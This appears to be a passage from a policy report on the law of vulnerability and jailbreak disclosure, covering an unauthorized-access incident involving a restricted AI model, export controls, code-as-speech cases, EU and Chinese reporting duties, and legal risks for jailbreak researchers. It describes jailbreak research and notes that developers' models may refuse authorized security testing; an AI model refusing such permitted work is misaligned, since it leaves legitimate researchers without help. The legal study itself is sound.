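A small group from a private Discord channel gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access and had been using the model since the day of the announcement, though not for cyberattacks.

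Anthropic told CBS News that it had found no sign of a breach beyond the contractor's systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have stopped these intruders, because they came in through a supplier.

The intrusion was still less serious than the LLaMA leak. As far as is known, the group could use Mythos Preview but didn't have a copy of it, so Anthropic could lock them out once it found them. But if they had used the model to write exploits, they could have kept those.

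## What does the law require, and what can it still control after publication?

The law has much more power over an exploit before publication than after. A government can order vendors to report flaws, and it can punish someone who sells a stolen exploit or uses one to break into a computer. But even export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, mostly stop applying once anyone can download the information.

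### Why export rules exempt public information

The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside these regulations once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on an open website is enough, and so is submitting it to a journal that will publish it if the editors accept it.

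The regulations can restrict careful sharing more than careless publication. A finder may need a licence to email an exploit to one colleague abroad, unless an exception for reporting vulnerabilities applies, but usually doesn't need one to post the same file publicly.

The exemption covers only unclassified material, so a leaked government exploit such as EternalBlue doesn't qualify just because it is online. The regulations also still apply to some published encryption software and to files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun.

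People who publish can also face penalties under other laws. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave the example of a scientist whose government grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance did not break the export rules, but the government could still punish the scientist for breaking the grant's terms. Someone who publishes a jailbreak in breach of a bounty's non-disclosure agreement is in a similar position.

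China proposed a comparable exemption on 16 October 2026, when it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the commerce ministry's explanation of the draft in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. They would otherwise ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and require an export licence for technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities.

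The hacking model GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, would presumably stay outside the controls. Z.ai could apparently publish a successor too, because open-source releases would get a nearly automatic licence. The draft also excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign attacker could therefore use a restricted model over the internet without this counting as an export. The controls seem better suited to keeping the technology in China than to preventing attackers from using its output.

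Both exemptions make practical sense, because a licensing rule for an exploit already on a public website only hinders people who obey it, and scientists need to exchange results across borders. The US exemption would not have protected Claude Fable 5 from the export order of June 2026, because Anthropic had never published the model's parameters. Such an order could do little about a model that people abroad have already downloaded.

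### Is an exploit protected speech?

The US Constitution also gives reason for caution, because code can count as speech. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment.

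An appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was unconstitutional, but withdrew its decision when it granted a rehearing. The government then loosened the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein's victory is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

Some restrictions on code are lawful even when courts treat code as speech. In late 1999, Eric Corley posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans distributing tools that bypass copy protection. A judge ordered Corley to remove the program and to stop knowingly linking to other copies.

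An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that DeCSS was speech, but reasoned that the program also had a function, since someone who knew nothing about encryption could run it to decrypt a film. The government may regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses. This makes working code and automated tools easier to restrict than an explanation of the flaw. The export exception for gun files makes a similar distinction, because it applies only to files that are ready to load into a manufacturing machine.

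In a parallel case in California, the DVD industry sued Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS, under trade secret law. A judge initially ordered the program removed. In 2004, an appeals court threw out that order because so many people had already copied DeCSS that the industry had not shown it was still a secret.

Corley lost and Bunner won largely because the DMCA bans distributing the tool no matter how many other people have it, while trade secret protection can end once the secret is widely published. But even Corley's defeat removed only his copy and his links, and anyone who wanted DeCSS could still find it elsewhere.

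Most exploits have nothing to do with copy protection, and no general US law bans publishing them. Giving one to a criminal to help with an attack can still be a crime. A jailbreak is harder to classify. It may be a paragraph of ordinary English, which looks more like speech than DeCSS did, but someone may be able to paste it into a model with no more understanding than they would need to run a program.

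### Europe's 24-hour reporting duty

Until 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to tell the authorities about a flaw (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required anyone who makes software or connected devices for the EU market to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

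The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines. Suppose the company behind Larkspur learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 5 October that thieves are using the flaw to copy guests' records.

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it must send an early warning.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must send a full notification.
- If it has a patch ready on 20 October, it must send a final report by 3 November.

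The company files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the security response team of the country where the company has its main base. That team passes it on to its counterparts in the countries where hotels can buy the program. The company must also inform affected users.

According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the duty covers products that were on sale before the Act took effect. It also continues after a company stops supporting a product. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the time limit can start with a customer complaint or a news story, but that companies don't have to search their old products for attacks. Organisations that support open-source projects have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the software, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

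Under the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it on someone's system without permission. A researcher's private proof of concept therefore doesn't start the 24-hour reporting period. But people can disagree about the evidence, as they did over early attacks on PHP, and the 24 hours may pass before they agree.

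### Is a government list of unfixed flaws too dangerous?

The early warning is usually due before a patch exists, so the EU platform will hold a changing list of unfixed flaws. In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, 56 security experts objected in an open letter, R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They warned that dozens of agencies would see the list, that hackers would try to steal it, and that governments could use the flaws for spying. EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter, added that governments might stockpile the reported flaws for their own hacking.

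The experts recognised that companies would not have to send a full technical analysis, but argued that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists, which resembles CERT/CC's warning against teasing. They wanted companies to report only after a patch was available, and agencies to be banned from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

EU lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline. They argue mainly that attackers already have the flaw, so keeping it secret leaves users exposed and prevents others from helping them. A national team that hears within a day can warn hospitals or power companies, and may notice that the same attackers have struck several products. The team can also delay sharing a report with other countries for justified security reasons, under conditions the Commission specified in December 2025.

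That answer is strong for a flaw that many criminals are using, but weaker for a zero-day that one group is saving for a few victims, because a leak could give the flaw to thousands of other attackers. As with an embargo, each extra team that sees the report makes a leak more likely. The right to delay sharing reduces that risk only when officials recognise the danger and exercise that right.

The platform went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), so there is little experience yet to show whether the warnings justify the risk.

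### China's broader rule

The objection applies more strongly to China, which since September 2021 has required vendors to report vulnerabilities whether or not attackers are using them.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws must a vendor report? | Those attackers already use | Any it learns of in its products |
| How quickly? | 24 hours for the first warning | Two days |
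| To whom? | A national response team and ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| May a finder publish before a patch? | The Act doesn't forbid it | Generally not |

The Chinese rules also bar finders from publishing programs designed to exploit a flaw for harmful purposes, and from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's vendor. The second restriction rules out much of the international cooperation that coordinated disclosure relies on when a flaw affects many vendors.

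China's response to Log4Shell showed that it expects companies to report flaws promptly to the government, not only to the software's maintainer. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud followed the usual norms and reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintained the software. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

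In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that some of the vulnerability reports shared by the ministry reach organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations abroad. This does not show which flaws the spies have used, but flaws that no attacker has discovered are far more useful to them than flaws already under attack.

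### How the US government decides what to keep

The United States doesn't require vendors to report every flaw to the government, but its agencies find and buy flaws themselves. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack.

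An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosure or secrecy. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board votes. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, along with the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is to the government. If the board decides to disclose it, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year.

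The annual review matters because the risk of keeping a flaw secret accumulates. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue for about five years. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that an outsider finds a flaw in that time is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. At the upper estimate of 20% a year, it is 67%. If AI has raised the rate, a flaw that was reasonable to keep secret in 2017 may not be now. This calculation also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue became public.

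Outsiders can't check whether the board weighs these risks well. The government reported that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 financial year, but not how many it kept. Agencies can also leave a flaw out of the process if an agreement with the seller prevents them from sharing it. In 2016, the FBI paid outsiders to unlock an attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The VEP is a policy rather than a statute, so a president can change it without Congress.

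### The clearinghouse of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created another place where flaws could accumulate. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part.

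The clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, so that groups don't search the same code. It also finds and confirms vulnerabilities, decides which ones need fixing first, and helps distribute the patches. These priorities are sensible when maintainers are complaining about duplicates and false alarms, but the order gives the clearinghouse no power to make vendors fix anything.

The order doesn't mention the VEP either. If the clearinghouse confirms a serious flaw that the NSA would like to use, section 2(d) suggests the flaw should be patched but doesn't forbid the agency from using it in the meantime. A company deciding whether to share its findings would want to know clearly whether the agency could do that. The signatories of the European letter wanted the law to ban such use for the same reason.

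Section 2(d) concerns software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't create the clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed. Under Section 3, AI developers could voluntarily let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order specifies that this section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the government used its export powers against Fable 5 anyway. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, complained in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that no public technical threshold governed that decision.

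### Can testing a model get someone into trouble?

Looking for jailbreaks without permission usually breaks the developer's terms of service. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which may end a research project. Computer-crime and copyright law pose more serious risks.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law by looking up information in a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account seems to be in a similar position, but a prosecutor might argue that tricking a classifier is like getting past a password check.

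Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department can withdraw that policy, and companies can still sue. The policy also applies more clearly to testing whether data can be stolen than to testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because the latter may not count as security research.

Copyright law creates a separate problem because the DMCA restricts bypassing access controls as well as distributing tools like DeCSS. The Library of Congress allows an exception for good-faith security research, but supporters must renew it every three years. Petitions for the 2027–2030 period were due on 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. In 2024, the Library refused a broader exception for research on AI bias and similar problems. It reasoned that the main obstacle was companies' control over their own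 platforms, such as their power to close accounts, which a copyright exception would not change.

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers asked AI developers for two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would commit not to sue over good-faith research, and under a technical one, it would commit not to close the researchers' accounts. To qualify, researchers would have to follow the usual disclosure rules, such as notifying the developer and protecting users' privacy.

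The technical promise may be more useful, since account closures are a more common danger than lawsuits. But a company can give up only its own claims, so it can't prevent action by a prosecutor or by a rival whose model has the same weakness. Only legislation can give wider protection. In December 2025, Portugal amended its cybercrime law to protect researchers who meet conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly.

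*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills from seven American states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None makes researchers liable, but none protects people who use an AI model for authorised security work either.

Disclose.io fears that developers will now refuse more of these requests, because the laws give them a reason to block anything that resembles a cyberattack and little reason to check whether the user has permission. It presents this as an inference, and the effect may be small, since developers were already refusing such requests and most of these bills concern catastrophes with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

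Connecticut, at least, defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, so a hotel that pays someone to attack its own copy of Larkspur isn't commissioning a cyberattack. The test therefore isn't one of the risks a developer must plan for, but the developer's model may still refuse to help with it.

### Must a developer act on a jailbreak?

No US or EU law appears to require a developer to accept a report of a jailbreak, fix the jailbreak by a set date or tell the public about it. When SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons, it broke no known rule on handling such reports.

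The Cyber Resilience Act was written for flaws in products, and it is uncertain whether it covers jailbreaks. A chatbot app might count as a product, but many hosted services fall outside the Act. A court or regulator would have to decide whether a jailbreak is an actively exploited vulnerability when the criminal using it breaks the developer's rules but is also a customer with a valid account.

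Broader AI laws can create an indirect duty to fix a jailbreak. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and did nothing would struggle to show that it had met its duty to reduce those risks. However, the Act sets no deadline for fixing individual jailbreaks.

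California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can penalise a company that breaks a promise in its framework, such as fixing severe jailbreaks within a week, but a company can avoid that risk by promising less. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition mainly covers events such as deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model, so a jailbreak found and reported before anyone is hurt would not normally qualify.

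China comes closest to imposing a direct duty. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to run a complaints channel, publish how long they take to respond, and handle the complaints they receive. If they find a model has produced illegal content, they must stop the output, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report the matter to the authorities. These rules would cover both a jailbreak that produces bomb instructions and one that gets the model to criticise the Communist Party.
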